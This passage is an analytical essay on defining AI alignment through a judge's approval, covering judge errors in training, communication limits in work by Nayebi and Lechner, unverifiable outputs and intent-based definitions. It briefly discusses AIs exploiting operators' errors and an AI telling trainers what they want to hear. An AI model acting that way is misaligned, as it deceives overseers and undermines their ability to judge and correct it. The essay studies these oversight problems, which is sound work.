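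Occasional errors by the judge can also do a lot of damage. Suppose every question has the same unknown answer, and the AIs can have four different exchanges about each question. Three lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong one. If the exchanges are chosen at random, about three-quarters of the verdicts are right, so the AIs soon learn the answer. One strategy makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

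Then suppose that in a third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong answer whatever the AIs say. The right answer wins three-quarters of the remaining rounds, which is half of all rounds. The verdicts are no more informative than coin tosses, so the AIs are wrong half the time.

For other problems, the effect can be much larger. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the AIs would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. So if d is 10, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could leave the AIs wrong in 10% of them, up to a constant factor. In ordinary training, where the learner sees the correct answers, replacing k of them with false ones adds little more than k mistakes in the long run.

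### How much the judge has to communicate

The AI also needs enough information about what the judge wants. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. The members of a group of N people and AIs start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They agree when their estimates of how well each objective is met very likely differ by no more than a small amount ε.

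Nayebi deliberately defines safety relative to the person's own preferences. Nobody has to write the objective down, as long as each party can evaluate it. This makes the results relevant to approval-based definitions, but it also means the person and the AI can agree on a mistake.

The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), states that for some objectives, the number of bits any method needs to reach agreement grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε).

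A simple case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a person values an outcome at some number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the AI has to guess it to within 1 at least 90% of the time. The AI makes one guess per message, and each guess covers a range of at most 2, so covering 90% of the scale takes at least 45 different messages, or six bits. Guessing to within 0.1 takes nine bits.

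Six bits is less than a single letter takes up in ordinary computer text. Communicating objectives becomes impractical only when there are a great many of them and knowing some doesn't help predict the others. If a person had an unrelated standard for each of the 1.1 trillion contracts that can be made from 40 optional clauses, communicating all the standards would take about six trillion bits.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives instead. The conclusion is too strong, because the theorem shows only that some sets of objectives are intractable. People's standards overlap a great deal. An AI that learns why a lawyer rejects one hidden penalty can predict her verdict on many others, and it may have learned much of this from ordinary text before anyone gives it feedback. But keeping the list short is still sensible,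 even if the worst case is rare.

The factor N² also looks too high for the example in the 2025 proof, where each party has a number and they must all agree on the total. The proof adds up the bits that each pair needs, but one message can serve several pairs. Ten parties form 45 pairs, but nine messages can collect a running total and nine more can send it back.

Nayebi proves that two fully rational parties can always agree about one objective, but the guaranteed limit on the number of messages grows with D, the number of possible situations. An earlier theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on D if the parties start with the same beliefs. Nayebi also proves that the amount of communication must grow with D for one class of methods, in which each bit can change beliefs only gradually and the parties first build a shared starting point.

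In practice, the examples used to train real AIs leave out rare situations. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million cases and developers sample 100,000 cases at random, there is about a 90% chance that none of the samples includes it. The AI then never receives the judge's verdict on that situation, even if the verdict would be clear and correct. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm.

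### What to do about outputs nobody can check

One response is to apply the definition only to outputs the judge can check. This works well for a delivery route that must be a round trip of under 900 kilometres, or for code with a precise specification and a formal proof. The definition gives a correct verdict in these cases, and nobody has to settle harder questions about human values first. But it then gives no verdict on whether a business strategy is wise or a research direction is promising, and these judgments are among the things people most want from advanced AI.

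Relying only on what is easy to check could also put people at a disadvantage. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because it measures neither maintainability nor goodwill. He feared that people who limited themselves this way would lose out to AIs that could use all their own knowledge to plan.

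We could also keep the definition general and count every unchecked output as unapproved. A cautious judge treats programs that might not halt this way, and it makes sense wherever a mistake would be irreversible. The definition then always gives a verdict, and if the checks are sound, a dishonest AI can't benefit from a claim merely because nobody can refute it. But many good outputs fail. A judge who accepted only results with a Lean proof would reject more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release, many of which may well be correct.

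Withholding approval doesn't always keep people safe. Suppose the judge can't check the claim that a bridge is safe or the claim that it is unsafe. She approves neither, but someone still has to decide whether to close the road. Here the rule needs a default action as well as a default verdict, and choosing that action requires some of the judgement the judge couldn't make.

An operator could also judge how the AI produced the output, as the lottery company would by watching the contractor toss the coin. Christiano hoped that an agent could seek approval for its internal decisions as well as its final actions. It would then run a calculation because its operator would approve of running it, and would have no reason to search for actions that exploit the operator's errors. This could help with plans whose results take decades to appear, because the operator can judge each decision when the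 agent makes it.

But a reasonable process can still lead to a bad result. A critic also objected that the operator could misjudge internal decisions just as he misjudges actions. Neural networks also don't work in steps that people can readily assess. If developers require steps that people understand, they may have to give up the knowledge that made the AI useful, as the astronomer would if she accepted only predictions that came with a derivation.

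Finally, we could define alignment by what the AI is trying to do. In Christiano's later work, an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug after an honest mistake is still trying to help her patient, while a fraudster who happens to recommend the right one isn't. This definition makes the same distinction between AIs, and its verdict doesn't change when a better opponent becomes available or the judge gets more time. It also explains what is wrong with the AI that tells its trainers what they want to hear, which an approval-based definition can't do if the trainers never find out.

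This definition is closer to what most people mean by alignment, but it is harder to apply. People often can't tell what an AI is trying to do, and it is unclear whether every neural network is trying to do anything in particular. An AI with good intentions may also be incompetent, so people would still need to check its code before using it in a hospital. Developers can't reward good intentions directly, and in practice they have to infer them largely from outputs that someone has judged.
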